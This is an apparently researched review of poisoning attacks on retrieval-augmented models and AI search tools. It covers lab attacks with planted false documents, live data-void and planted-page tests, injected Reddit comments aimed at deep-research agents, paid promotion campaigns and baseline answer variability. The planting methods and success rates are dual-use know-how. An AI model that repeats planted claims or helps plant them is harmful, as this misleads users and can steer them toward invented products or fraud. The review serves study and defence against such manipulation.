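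When a model reads all the retrieved documents together, adding correct ones helps against a plain false claim, but much less against one that looks authoritative. *One Shot Dominance* used 118 questions that GPT-3.5 could answer correctly without documents. With equal numbers of true and false documents, GPT-4o gave the false answer 17.9% of the time. With three true documents for every false one, it did so 2.5% of the time. When the false documents included invented institutional backing and recent dates, those rates rose to 55.5% and 46.1%.

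### From five planted texts to one

In their 2024 experiments, Zou and colleagues achieved the highest attack success rates when they planted five texts per question in a system that retrieved five. On Natural Questions, nearly all the retrieved texts were planted. Google's PaLM 2 answered 70% of the questions correctly before the attack and gave the attacker's answer to 97% afterwards. The researchers assumed that the attacker knew the questions but had no access to the retriever, the model or the rest of the corpus.

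In this result the attacker controls almost the whole input, so it doesn't measure the influence of one source. With a single text per question, the same method succeeded on 44% to 67% of Natural Questions items in *One Shot Dominance*, and on 30% to 46% when Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested it for *ToxicRAG*.

Zou and colleagues also planted false passages without adjusting them to match the question more closely. On HotpotQA, the system retrieved 99% of these passages, and the attack succeeded every time. On Natural Questions, it retrieved 48%, and the attack succeeded 69% of the time. Ordinary misinformation that directly answers a question may therefore have much of the effect of a specially prepared text, although the researchers planted these passages in sets of five, and a model had written them specifically for those questions.

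Later researchers limited the attacker to one document. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) was an early example. In Lu and colleagues' tests, the stronger of the paper's two attack variants succeeded on 73% to 77% of Natural Questions items.

The main attack in *One Shot Dominance* presents the false answer with a connected chain of evidence and signs of authority. The researchers searched the full corpora and tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. The attack's average success rate was 87.0% on HotpotQA, 81.5% on MS MARCO and 77.8% on Natural Questions. Three rounds of related discussion beforehand lowered its success rate against GPT-3.5 from 90% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 74% to 57% on Natural Questions. The researchers suggest that the earlier turns gave the model evidence for the correct answer.

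Qian's attack needs more knowledge because the attacker uses the retriever's internal parameters to keep a fluent document close to the question. The system ranked the document in its top five results for 76.8% of questions, and Llama-2-7B gave the attacker's answer on 57.5%. When Qian tested the finished documents on five retrievers that the attack had not used, the average share in the top ten fell from 84.6% to 64.7%, and success rates were between 35% and 44%.

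The false claim may not account for all of that 57.5%. When Qian planted documents that matched the questions but did not contain the attacker's answer, the measured success rate was still 21.3%. Documents that contained the false answer but lacked the adjustment for retrieval had a lower rate, 14.7%. The paper does not explain how including the false claim could lower the rate, so small differences between its figures are weak evidence.

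Lu and colleagues' attack, ToxicRAG, presents the false answer as an update to what people used to believe. It succeeded on 86% to 91% of Natural Questions items, 74% to 80% of HotpotQA items and 61% to 63% of MS MARCO items. The attacker does not need to know which retriever or model the system uses.

However, the corpora in the main ToxicRAG tests were very small. For Natural Questions, the researchers kept only 115 to 127 genuine passages and added 100 planted ones, so nearly half of the corpus was false. They also state that their retrieval measure counts any planted document as a hit, even one written for a different question. A retrieval rate of 100% therefore does not show that the model received the document planted for the question it was answering, and we cannot split the success rate into retrieval and adoption as we could in the GPT-4o example.

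In the MS MARCO test, which had 9,139 genuine passages, the system retrieved at least one planted document for 66% of questions, so it retrieved the document planted for the question being asked at most 66% of the time. Llama-3-8B gave the attacker's answer to 62% of questions. If the planted documents caused those answers, the model gave the attacker's answer at least 94% of the time when the system retrieved the matching document.

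| Test on Natural Questions | Planted per question | Genuine passages | Models | Success rate | What the attacker knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | 5 | 2.7 million | 8, including GPT-4 | 88–97% | The questions |
| *One Shot Dominance* | 1 | 2.7 million | 6, including GPT-4o | 74–81% | The questions |
| Qian | 1 | 361,000 | 4, mostly with about 7 billion parameters | 49–58% | The questions and the retriever's parameters |
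| Lu and colleagues | 1 | 115–127 | 4, with 4 to 8 billion parameters | 86–91% | The questions |

The table does not rank the attacks because, as Xu and colleagues point out, success rates from different papers rest on different targets, budgets and assumptions. The scoring also differs. Zou and colleagues and *One Shot Dominance* count any response that contains the attacker's answer as a success, even if it mentions the answer only to reject it. When Qian scored the same responses with two methods, text matching gave a success rate of 68.9%, while a GPT-4 judge that checked whether the response endorsed the answer gave 57.5%.

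Repeating a test can also change the result. Lu and colleagues report 88% for Llama-3-8B on Natural Questions in their main experiment but 71% in a later comparison of retrievers, apparently with the same settings. That gap is larger than any of ToxicRAG's leads over its strongest rival.

### What the laboratory tests leave out

Every one of these experiments begins with the false document already in the corpus. A fuller estimate needs a third factor:

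attack success ≈ P(document enters the corpus) × P(R) × P(A | R).

Laboratory tests assume that every planted page gets into the system's index. If moderators removed half of the planted pages before a system indexed them, the 84% success rate in the GPT-4o example would fall to 42%. Zou and colleagues argue that attackers could realistically plant pages, citing an estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. In Qian's study, reviewers rated 78% of the attack passages as likely to survive review, but the exercise was small and simplified, and no passages were actually submitted. Attacks through public web pages test whether planted text gets indexed in practice.

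The attacker is also assumed to know the questions in advance. Xu and colleagues found this assumption in 33 of 64 papers mainly about attacks, and 14 of 15 evaluation studies mainly used fixed questions. Paraphrasing the questions made little difference in *One Shot Dominance*. In Qian's stricter test, 57.5% of the attacks worked on the original wording, but only 38.9% kept working through three rewordings. Web assistants add more uncertainty because they write their own search queries.

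Many of the models are small or old. Qian's four date from 2023, and none in the table is newer than 2025. But in the trivia experiment, two recent models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, followed a false sentence nearly every time when it was the only passage they were given. Newer models may still be better at weighing conflicting passages, which that experiment did not test.

The benchmarks may understate the danger because their questions are mostly about settled facts, which the model has already learned and the corpus covers well. Qian found that well-established constants, such as the speed of light, accounted for about 18% of the attack's failures. A question about a new product or a little-known person is easier to attack, since the model may have learned nothing about the subject and the planted page may be the only one that gives an answer.

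The questions also have short answers that a program can check. Zou and colleagues chose such questions deliberately, and *One Shot Dominance* lists open-ended questions and reasoning tasks as untested. In a long report, a false document might change one sentence, the choice of topics or the final recommendation, and a test that searches for a single wrong name would not distinguish between these effects.

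## Planted pages and comments in live AI search

In February 2026, the BBC reporter Thomas Germain published an article called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his own website. The article, which took 20 minutes to write, named him the champion and cited a South Dakota contest he had invented. Within a day, Google's Gemini and AI Overviews and ChatGPT were repeating the claim, but Anthropic's Claude was not, according to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026).

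Unlike the laboratory researchers, who put false documents straight into the corpus, Germain needed search engines to find and return his article. He says in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that his site doesn't get much traffic, but he had almost no competition. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that Google's data show a flat line for searches on the subject, which makes the subject easy to dominate.

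### One page on an empty topic

A data void is a subject on which the web has little or no content. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, measured how often a single page can fill one. They invented 56 claims and terms, such as "algorithmic sanctuary zones" and the idea that small aircraft are always red, and published one web page about each. After 25 days, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about every topic in neutral, excited and sceptical tones.

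The planted page appeared in 156 of the 504 answers, or 31%. Of these, 144 cited the page. The other 12 either used its invented details without a citation or only listed the link.

Of the 149 answers that cited the page or used its content, 40 included a warning or expressed doubt. The other 109, about 22% of all answers, passed on the content without either. Sceptical questions drew warnings more often than neutral ones (41% compared with 16%), but the researchers found no large effect of tone on whether the planted page appeared.

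Where the researchers hosted the page mattered most. Pages on a website more than six years old appeared in 56% of answers. New pages appeared in 29% when the researchers submitted them to Google by hand, and in none of 135 answers when they left search engines to discover them. Adding statistics, citations and a summary to the page made no detectable difference, although the study was too small to rule out a modest one.

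Claims tied to a recent event were the most likely to appear, and conspiracy theories were the least likely. Guerra and colleagues suggest that search tools favour recent pages and that loaded questions may trigger safeguards, but they did not test either explanation.

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, also found that the choice of website mattered. They first asked ten AI search tools 120 questions and recorded 17,211 citations. Each tool's 20 most-cited sites supplied between 20.5% and 70.8% of its citations. On average, eight of each tool's ten most-cited sites let ordinary users publish.

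The researchers then wrote matched pairs of articles about five niche places. They put one article from each pair on a site the tools often cited and the other on a site the tools rarely or never cited. The article on the often-cited site always appeared in answers first. On the other sites, the best result took 20 posts, and 40 posts on a self-hosted WordPress site earned no citation within a week. This is not a fixed rule, since Germain's personal website did much better.

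Publishing more posts on an often-cited site had diminishing returns. One post on the Chinese portal Sohu received 24 citations across the ten tools, while 20 posts about a different invented topic received 128.

### A made-up concept, a product and an opinion

For their main experiment in April 2026, Liu and colleagues published articles on three topics across nine platforms. They included distinctive phrases and numbers so that they could recognise the articles' content in an answer. Because each topic had nine pages, the experiment tested the influence of one publisher rather than one document.

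Within seven days, eight of the ten tools cited the articles about a made-up concept, including all four that mainly serve the English-language web (ChatGPT, Google AI, Grok and Perplexity). The articles on the other two topics did much worse.

| Topic | Tools that cited an article | Later answers that cited one | Later answers that repeated a planted detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up concept | 8 of 10 | 63% | 32% |
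| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36% | 5% |
| Opinion on a topic already under discussion | 3 of 10 | 19% | 4% |

The last two columns cover only answers from the day a tool first cited an article on that topic onward. Across all 1,004 answers in the week, 17.5% cited an article and 7.5% repeated a planted detail. Perplexity cited the articles about the made-up concept in 37% of its later answers and never repeated a planted detail.

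The invented product had no earlier coverage either, so a lack of coverage does not guarantee success. Some questions about it asked for comparisons and buying advice, and the web already has plenty of such material on real products. That may explain the weaker result, but the researchers caution that the topic, the competition and the type of question all changed together.

They repeated the test with ten more invented topics, including places, foods and entertainment, and published three posts on each. For nine of the ten topics, at least one answer cited a post or repeated a detail from one. Of the 2,100 answers, 32.4% cited a post and 28.8% repeated something from one.

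The researchers deleted the main experiment's articles after 11 days, but Doubao, ByteDance's assistant, was still citing the ones about the made-up concept when the test ended four days later. Cached copies or slow index updates could explain this.

### When an official page disagrees

When a false page is the only one on its topic, no other page contradicts it. In *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*, Makosiewicz (2025) added a page that contradicted the false one. Makosiewicz, who works for the search-marketing software company Ahrefs, created a website for an invented paperweight company, Xarumei, and asked eight AI products 56 questions about it.

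He then published an official FAQ, which denied, for example, that anyone had ever acquired the company. At the same time he published three false accounts that contradicted the FAQ and one another: a blog post, a Reddit thread and an article on Medium, where anyone can publish. When he asked the questions again, Gemini and Perplexity repeated planted falsehoods in 37% to 39% of their answers. Two versions of ChatGPT did so in under 7% and cited the FAQ in 84%. Claude continued to say that the company did not exist.

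The Medium article was the most effective. It was written as an investigation that debunked obvious falsehoods about the company and then supplied a false founder, location and production figures. Five of the eight products repeated its details rather than the FAQ's. Makosiewicz concluded that the most detailed story wins in AI search, even if it is false.

Roger Montti disputes this in Search Engine Journal's *Ahrefs Tested AI Misinformation, But Proved Something Else*. He argues that a company with no history has no official truth, so an AI system had no reason to trust the FAQ more than the Medium article. In the FAQ, the company also declined to give many details, while the false accounts included names and numbers. Of the 56 questions, 49 contained an assumption, such as that the company's glass paperweights had a defect rate. He concludes that the experiment shows AI systems use text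 that fits the question, whether or not the text is true.

Montti's objections limit what we can conclude from the test about established companies, which have years of independent coverage, but they don't explain the whole result. The FAQ included flat denials as well as refusals, and ChatGPT mostly followed it when asked the same leading questions, so the choice of AI product mattered as well as the wording. Because Makosiewicz published the FAQ and all three false accounts together, we can't isolate the influence of any one of them.

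### Topics with plenty of coverage

Few live tests have targeted topics that many pages already cover. *Experiment on the AI recommendation shelf* describes one that used an invented deodorant brand, Morrowen. Three weeks after the brand's website went online, ChatGPT listed Morrowen first in all four answers to questions about skin irritation from baking soda and magnesium. It did not mention the brand in any of 13 broader searches, such as searches for the best deodorant or for aluminium-free deodorants. Claude and Gemini never mentioned it.

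Guerra and colleagues tied one of their claims, about an acrylic-nails company, to the heavily reported Epstein files. The planted page appeared in one of nine answers, compared with 31% across the whole study. They describe this as an anecdotal check, and nine answers are too few to establish a rate.

In at least one apparent exception, a writer for Search Engine Land published a list of the "best landscapers in Melbourne" on a new test site, and the list reached AI answers within two weeks. Requests for recommendations may be easier to influence than factual questions because an answer can add one more name without rejecting the others, whereas a model has to reject Everest to say that Mount Fuji is the highest mountain.

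None of these tests kept the subject the same while varying how much had been written about it. Guerra and colleagues say a fair comparison would need to do this. It would also raise ethical problems, since researchers would have to plant false claims about subjects people are already looking up.

### A comment on a page that agents already read

Instead of trying to get a new page to outrank the existing ones on a crowded topic, an attacker can comment on a page that already ranks well. Zhang and colleagues, the Cornell Tech researchers who studied deep-research agents, tested this approach with 176 questions in 11 topic groups, including cancelling Xfinity internet service, Mexican restaurants near Austin, and dating apps for divorced men over 50. They chose topics on which people value community advice and manipulation could be profitable, so the results do not represent searches in general.

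They ran the questions through three open systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, which used Google's search results and a small OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini. To find pages worth targeting, they defined the recurrence of a page u for an agent and a group of questions Q:

recurrence(u) = (questions in Q for which the agent retrieves u) / (all questions in Q).

A page's recurrence is the fraction of related questions for which an agent retrieves it, so a page retrieved for 8 of 11 questions has a recurrence of 0.73. OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for all 11 questions about two competing vacuum cleaners, so the video's recurrence was 1. In each system, at least 10 of the 11 groups of related questions had a page of user-generated content that was retrieved for two or more questions.

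User-generated pages made up 17% to 23% of what the three systems retrieved, and more than half of those pages came from Reddit. The researchers could see only the citations for commercial agents. User-generated pages accounted for 12.1% of Gemini Deep Research's citations, but OpenAI Deep Research cited only three such pages in 176 reports.

The researchers emulated the attack and posted nothing on the live web. For each system and topic group, they chose the user-generated page that the system had retrieved most often. Their software intercepted the search results and added about 13 words promoting an invented product or business to the chosen page's snippet, but only when the search returned that page. A snippet is the extract of about 25 words that accompanies a search result.

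| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Share of all runs** | | | |
| Search returned the altered page | 61% | 76% | 57% |
| Report cited the page | 61% | 55% | 34% |
| Report named the invented entity | 31% | 37% | 22% |
| **Share of runs in which search returned the page** | | | |
| Report cited the page | 100% | 73% | 60% |
| Report named the invented entity | 51% | 49% | 38% |

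The range of 38% to 51% in the paper's abstract applies only when the agent has received the altered snippet. The overall range is 22% to 37%. For STORM, the overall rate is the retrieval rate multiplied by the adoption rate, 0.762 × 0.486 = 0.37. The same product describes laboratory attacks.

Altering three pages instead of one raised STORM's overall rate from 37% to 46%, and altering every page from one subreddit raised it to 51%. With a whole subreddit altered, OmniThink's agent received planted text in 86% of runs, but only 20% of reports named the invented entity, slightly fewer than with a single altered page. OmniThink selects the passages most similar to each part of its report, which probably filtered out some of the planted text.

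The snippet test favours the attacker by assuming that search engines will include a new comment in the snippet, when they might choose other text. A second test avoided this by adding about 130 words to the end of full Reddit threads, with three altered pages per group. The added text made up less than 4% of what the agents retrieved. Even so, the invented entity appeared in 30% to 53% of reports when the agent had received the text, and in 18% to 31% of all reports. Both tests still assume that the comment survives moderation and that search engines index it. However, the added text always came last, where an agent is least likely to use it, whereas a real attacker could try to get a comment voted to the top.

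Many of these topics already had plenty of coverage. The web has many pages about Mexican restaurants near Austin, for example, and agents that received the altered snippet added the invented restaurant to a list of real ones in 27% to 63% of reports. The range was 45% to 100% for an invented alternative to AAA's roadside assistance and 0% to 30% for an invented cryptocurrency. So a lack of competing pages helps a new page to be found, but a comment can reach an agent on a crowded topic if the page it appears on already ranks well.

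This route depends on agents using user-generated pages. For weight-loss supplements, each system had at most one recurring user-generated page, and the altered page never came up. The researchers suggest that pages from health authorities may dominate the results for that topic.

### Supplements

Zhang and colleagues then tested a higher-stakes subject, using 460 questions collected from Reddit posts about supplements and related substances. These substances have little authoritative evidence behind them, and US regulators have not approved most of them. The researchers gave the questions to Co-STORM and added a short testimonial to the Reddit snippets it retrieved. In their published example, the supposed user was disappointed by the substance and switched to a compound that does not exist.

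The agent received the planted text for 99 of the 460 questions (21.5%). The invented compound appeared in 46 reports, which is 10% of the total and 46.5% of the cases where the agent received the text. The paper calls these recommendations, but the test counted any report that named the compound. In the example, the report says that some users switched to the compound for better energy and recovery. That is weaker than advising the reader to take it, but it still presents an invented experience as evidence.

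### Blocking user-generated sites

Removing user-generated sites from the search results stops this attack from working through those sites. Zhang and colleagues blocked eight of them, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, and ran the 176 questions through Co-STORM again. The agent did not search further to replace the missing pages, so it retrieved an average of 10.2 pages, down from 12.5.

The paper says that blocking degrades the reports, but the measured loss was very small. A language model graded each report for coverage, novelty, relevance and depth, and the average score fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. A measure of how much the sources differed from one another fell from 0.604 to 0.585. The researchers argue that these scores mostly reflect how well the model writes and do not capture the value of first-hand accounts. This is plausible, since someone trying to cancel an internet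 contract may learn more from other customers than from the provider. But the test did not measure how useful or accurate the reports were, so the actual loss from blocking is still unknown. It could also be greater for OmniThink, which retrieves fewer than half as many pages as Co-STORM.

A fixed list of sites also misses smaller forums and hacked websites. Detecting the planted text worked poorly. The planted snippets were more fluent than ordinary posts, so a filter that removes unnatural text would tend to discard genuine posts.

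### Paid campaigns and the response to them

Companies already sell this kind of influence. Liu and colleagues paid a vendor $14 to promote an invented imaging technique. Within 28 minutes, the vendor had published 13 posts on five Chinese sites, using accounts that had previously posted about unrelated businesses. An hour later, Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated its invented terms. This single purchase shows that such a service can work, but not how often it does. Companies also publish rankings that put themselves first, and PPC Land reports that Google's AI Overviews often cite these rankings.

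Reddit's moderators deal with similar promotion. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* reports that the r/biohackers community banned discussion of peptides, short protein fragments that some people take as supplements, because promotional posts had become overwhelming. One of the community's moderators described a thread in which an apparently ordinary user asked for advice about cholesterol and posted screenshots from a dose-tracking app. Once people had replied, the user added a link to the app. The moderator, who eventually deleted the thread, believes the app's makers wrote the post and used bots to add comments.

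These cases show attempts to manipulate AI answers, but not that a chatbot repeated the promotion or that anyone was harmed. The experiments can't show this either, because the researchers chose harmless subjects or kept their text off the live web. The Cornell Tech questions included requests for Amazon's and Xfinity's customer-service numbers, where a false answer could connect a caller to a fraudster, but the planted text in the published Xfinity examples promoted an invented cancellation service, not a false number.

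Some evidence about political content comes from outside experiments. Alyukov and colleagues, cited by Guerra and colleagues, found that several chatbots had used websites linked to Kremlin disinformation. They attribute this to a shortage of other pages on the topics, not to the volume of disinformation online.

Liu and colleagues sent their findings to the operators of all ten tools. The operators of six, including ChatGPT and Google AI, acknowledged the report and said they would consider it in future product development, but did not commit to a specific change. Guerra and colleagues told OpenAI that ChatGPT's interface shows the search queries ChatGPT writes, which would help an attacker tailor a page to those queries. Google labels its AI Overviews as experimental and acknowledges that they may contain mistakes, according to PPC Land. A German court has ruled that Google can be held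 liable for what AI Overviews show, according to 404 Media.

Reddit told 404 Media that it has been detecting manipulated content for 20 years and will require suspicious automated accounts to verify that a human is behind them. It also said that campaigns for chatbot visibility can backfire when users notice them. Zhang thinks the problem is mainly for AI companies to solve, because moderators often can't tell a planted comment from a sincere one. Banning recommendations altogether would also be impractical on some forums, such as one about food in Austin.

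## How much answers change without an attack

In the study by Guerra and colleagues, planted pages appeared in 31% of answers, so most people who asked about one of those topics once would not have seen the planted text. AI systems give varying answers to the same question even when no one has planted a page. To tell whether a page changed an answer, we need to know how much answers to that question vary without it.

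Volatility, the variation in answers or cited sources, has several causes. Answers differ between runs minutes apart, when the web has hardly changed. They drift over weeks, as the systems write different searches and their indexes change. They can also shift suddenly when one identifiable source appears, such as a viral post. If someone compares one answer from before a page went online with one from afterward, the difference between them combines all these kinds of variation.

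### Comparing two lists

Suppose a user asks twice which dog breeds suit a small flat, and gets these lists:

| Place | First run | Second run | Breeds shared down to this place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pug | Poodle | 0 of 1 |
| 2 | Poodle | Pug | 2 of 2 |
| 3 | Whippet | Whippet | 3 of 3 |
| 4 | Beagle | Dachshund | 3 of 4 |

Jaccard overlap is the number of items in both lists divided by the number in at least one, ignoring order. Here three breeds appear in both lists and five appear altogether, so the overlap is 3/5 = 0.6.

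First-item agreement is 1 if the two lists start with the same item and 0 otherwise. Here it is 0. Its average over many pairs of answers is the share of pairs that agree on the first item.

Rank-biased overlap (RBO) takes order into account and gives the most weight to the top of the list. If A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on are the shares in the last column of the table, then

RBO = (1 − p) × (A₁ + pA₂ + p²A₃ + …),

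where p is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly the weight falls. With p = 0.7, the first four places get 30%, 21%, 14.7% and 10.3% of the weight. The remaining 24% belongs to places beyond the end of the lists, where the usual method assumes that the last observed share, 3/4, continues. The total for the two dog lists is 0.61. If both had begun with pug and then poodle, RBO would have been 0.91, while the Jaccard overlap would still have been 0.6.

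Researchers use the same measures to compare the sources that two answers cite.

### The same question, minutes apart

In the largest test of short-term variation, *Ask Again*, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) put 200 questions that call for a list to the public websites of ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. They asked each question on each site 50 times with the location set to Germany and 50 times with it set to the United States, collecting 60,000 responses in July 2026. A typical set of 50 runs took between three and seven minutes.

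Two answers to the same question named a different first item 32% of the time.

| System | Jaccard overlap | RBO (p = 0.7) | Same first item | Sets of 50 in which the first item changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.63 | 0.73 | 72% | 67% |
| Gemini | 0.60 | 0.68 | 66% | 74% |
| Perplexity | 0.57 | 0.67 | 66% | 81% |

The 32% is an average over very different questions. In about a quarter of the sets, all 50 answers began with the same item. Differences between questions accounted for 69% of the variation in RBO, compared with 3% for topics and about 1% for the choice of system. Answers to objective questions were more stable than answers to subjective ones, but most of the differences between questions had no obvious cause. Anyone testing a particular question therefore has to measure that question's baseline.

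Switching systems changed the answer more than asking the same system again. Average RBO was 0.69 between two runs of one system and 0.51 between runs of two different systems. When asked for three folk sports from the Indian state of Karnataka, ChatGPT and Gemini put Kambala first every time. Perplexity gave the same three sports in all 100 of its answers, and Kambala was not among them.

Differences in searching explain only part of this variation. Pairs of ChatGPT answers that used the same search query and cited the same websites still had an average RBO of only 0.82. However, such answers may have drawn on different pages, including uncited ones. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues could not separate the effects of retrieval, writing and the operators' own experiments.

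Reddit Answers, Reddit's AI search tool, gives a clearer view because it lists the posts behind each answer. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) asked it 10,000 questions three times each, with about five hours between runs. Exactly the same posts were used in 41.8% of pairs of runs for questions drawn from large communities and 24.6% for small ones. When the posts were the same, the text was nearly identical in 89.6% of pairs for large communities and 74.8% for small ones. When the posts differed, nearly identical text was extremely rare, at about one pair in 8,657 for large communities.

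Goyal and colleagues conclude that retrieval causes essentially all of the variation in Reddit Answers, but this may not hold for other products. Both searching and writing added variation when Chen and Koudas had the small model behind their ChatGPT data rank brands repeatedly. The rank correlation between repeats, where 1 would mean identical rankings, was 0.75 when the model read the same product descriptions each time and 0.56 when it searched for its own evidence.

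Ordinary search results vary too, but less. Grossman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, ran 100 queries twice at the same moment. The two sets of sources had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.78 for Google's ordinary results, 0.66 for AI Overviews and 0.46 for Gemini. Small changes of wording, such as "what's" for "what is", also mattered. They lowered the RBO of the sources in AI Overviews from 0.69 to 0.49. (These values use p = 0.9, which spreads the weight further down the list, so they are not comparable with the table above.)

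Systems also reverse yes-or-no answers, which may matter more than a different first item in a list of dog breeds. In September 2025, *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* asked five AI search systems questions that allow only "yes", "no" or a mixed answer, then repeated them five minutes later. The answer changed for 9% to 27% of questions, depending on the system, even though the researchers set the models' randomness to zero wherever they could. For example, AI Overviews first answered that the Spanish province of Soria does not border Navarre, then that it does.

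Answers may change partly because the available pages disagree. Google's top ten ordinary results all favored the same answer for only 16% of these questions. A reader of ordinary results can see this disagreement, but an AI system usually gives one verdict, which can change from run to run.

### Drift over weeks

To see how citations change over a longer period, Chen and Koudas asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity models commercial questions every day for 90 days and collected 158,099 answers. Most answers were about US home internet, and the rest were about business software. They counted how often each page was cited and compared each page only with others on the same website, so that popular websites would not distort the result.

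They then divided the home-internet data into six two-week windows and measured how much of the difference between pages in one window also appeared in another. Within a single window, 63% to 67% of the variation was repeatable, but much less of it persisted from one window to another.

| System | Variation still shared after two weeks | After ten weeks |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 40% | 14% |
| Gemini | 47% | 29% |
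| Perplexity | 22% | 0% |

The Perplexity figures are based on few citations, because its model cited nothing in 96% of answers. For the other two, a page's standing in June only weakly predicted its standing in September.

These percentages combine hundreds of questions over many days, which smooths out the variation between single answers. When the same question was run twice on one day, the ChatGPT model's search queries overlapped by 2.7% and the pages it cited by 15%.

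Search results were a far better predictor of ChatGPT's citations than the properties of the pages themselves. After the 90 days, Chen and Koudas replayed the home-internet questions through OpenAI's programming interface and recorded how often its search returned each page and how often it ranked the page in its top five. These two numbers explained 32% of the variation in ChatGPT citations between pages of the same website. Fourteen page properties, including length, age, headings and how well the text matched the questions, together explained 2.8%. Retrieval and citation are bound to be related, because the model cites only retrieved pages. In the smaller business-software data, retrieval explained 30% and page properties 10%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

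The replay also gives evidence that retrieval itself had changed over time. It explained 42% of the variation in citations from the last days of data collection, but only 14% from the first two weeks.

Sources can change in this way while the answers still cover much the same topics. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* repeated its queries after about two months. Only 18% of the links in AI Overviews appeared in both rounds, compared with 45% for Google's ordinary results, yet the answers covered largely the same range of topics. When Reddit Answers was asked the same question twice, its two answers were usually close in meaning even if the source posts had changed.

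We would expect this for a well-documented fact. Thousands of pages list Everest as the highest mountain, so a system could cite a different one every day without changing its answer. A count of changed citations therefore overstates how much the claims have changed. But topic coverage is an imprecise measure, because an answer can discuss a drug's side effects in both months and still reverse its conclusion about them.

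### When one website rises or collapses

A single website's share of citations can also change within days. In August 2026, Reddit's share of citations in ChatGPT's search answers fell from an average of 3.83% to 0.52%, according to data from the marketing firm Promptwatch in Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026). Reddit's citations fell much less in Google's products, 11% in AI Overviews and 31% in AI Mode. Promptwatch called the size of the ChatGPT drop provisional because it could not rule out a fault in its data collection.

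Nobody outside OpenAI has established the cause. ChatGPT changed how it writes its searches on 8 August, and Reddit's share began to slip that day. But the steepest fall came six days later, on 14 August, and Search Engine Journal points out that the search change does not by itself explain it. The commentator Simon Willison searched leaked copies of ChatGPT's system prompt for a new instruction against using Reddit and found none.

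Reddit's share of ChatGPT citations had swung similarly a year earlier. Reddit citations rose by 87% from 23 July 2025, to more than 10% of all ChatGPT citations, according to marketing data in Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Sending 52% Less Referral Traffic (Do You See That?)*. The share fell to around 2% that September, according to Klonick and DiResta's *Invisible Source Skew* (2026). One possible cause is that Google had just stopped letting automated tools fetch 100 search results at a time. The marketing firm Semrush suggested that this could not explain the whole drop and that OpenAI may have rebalanced its sources on purpose. Semrush also found that the share of ChatGPT responses citing Wikipedia fell from roughly 55% to less than 20%.

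The evidence for these jumps and collapses comes only from marketing firms, which sell advice on appearing in AI answers, choose which questions to track, and count in different ways. Several firms reported the 2025 collapse, so it probably happened, but its exact size is uncertain. *ChatGPT citation drops look like unannounced Google core updates* (Crowe, 2026) later reported that ChatGPT's citations of major publishers had fallen by up to 90% while the publishers' Google rankings stayed stable. The same caution applies to that report.

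If the Promptwatch figures are roughly right, a planted Reddit comment would have had a much better chance of reaching ChatGPT's answers in July 2026 than in late August, even if the comment and its thread stayed the same. An experimenter who planted a comment in July and measured its effect in late August might wrongly conclude that Reddit comments have little influence.

Smaller swings are normal. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, Sielinski (2026) asked OpenAI's search product the same 200 questions about multivitamins on nine consecutive days. Yahoo's share of the citations ranged from about 9% to 16%. Sielinski, who works for a firm that measures visibility in AI answers, also compared stored copies of the cited pages and found that most had not changed.

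### Trending stories and recent pages

Breaking news can leave a system with only one page that appears to answer a question. In December 2025, Grossman and colleagues searched for "who won jake paul or anthony joshua" hours before the two boxers were due to fight. AI Overviews named Jake Paul as the winner. It cited several sources, but only a Facebook post from a satirical sports account contained that claim.

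The researchers did not repeat the search without the post, so they did not measure its influence directly. Still, no other cited source contained the claim, and no true report of a winner could exist until the event was over, which left a temporary data void. Google may already limit the danger by showing fewer AI answers on new stories. Grossman and colleagues found an AI Overview for 4.8% of queries that had started trending in the previous five days, compared with 12.7% of those that had been trending for longer.

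A new page might also gain influence just because it is new. *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (2025) tested how seven models ranked passages by relevance when only the dates attached to them changed. All seven moved passages with newer dates up the list. The average year of the top ten results shifted forward by as much as 4.8 years, and one passage moved 95 places. The effect was weaker in larger models but did not disappear.

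Those models, which include GPT-4o and Llama 3, are now old, and the experiment tested ranking, not finished answers. Live systems also seem to favour recent pages, but the evidence is less clear. In Chen and Koudas's study, the ChatGPT model added the current year to 23% of its search queries, which would favour recent pages, while the Gemini model did so for only 2%. Among pages on the same website, older ones received about 5% fewer citations for each standard deviation of age, but this result did not pass all of the researchers' checks.

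### Testing whether one page changed the answers

Suppose someone publishes a page that praises the whippet, asks the dog-breed question once before and once after, and finds a new breed at the top. With a baseline of 32%, the top breed would change about one time in three without the page. If they try ten such questions, the chance that at least one first item changes anyway is 1 − 0.68¹⁰, or about 98%, assuming that the questions are independent and equally likely to change.

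Whether a test needs a measured baseline depends on what it counts. Planted-page experiments often use invented names, which a system would almost never produce without the page, so even one appearance is good evidence that the page had an effect. In these experiments, random variation between answers is mainly a problem when the page seems to have had no effect. A page that appears in 31% of answers will be missing from five runs in a row about 16% of the time. Tests of real brands, disputed claims or the order of a list need a measured baseline because the outcome can occur without the page.

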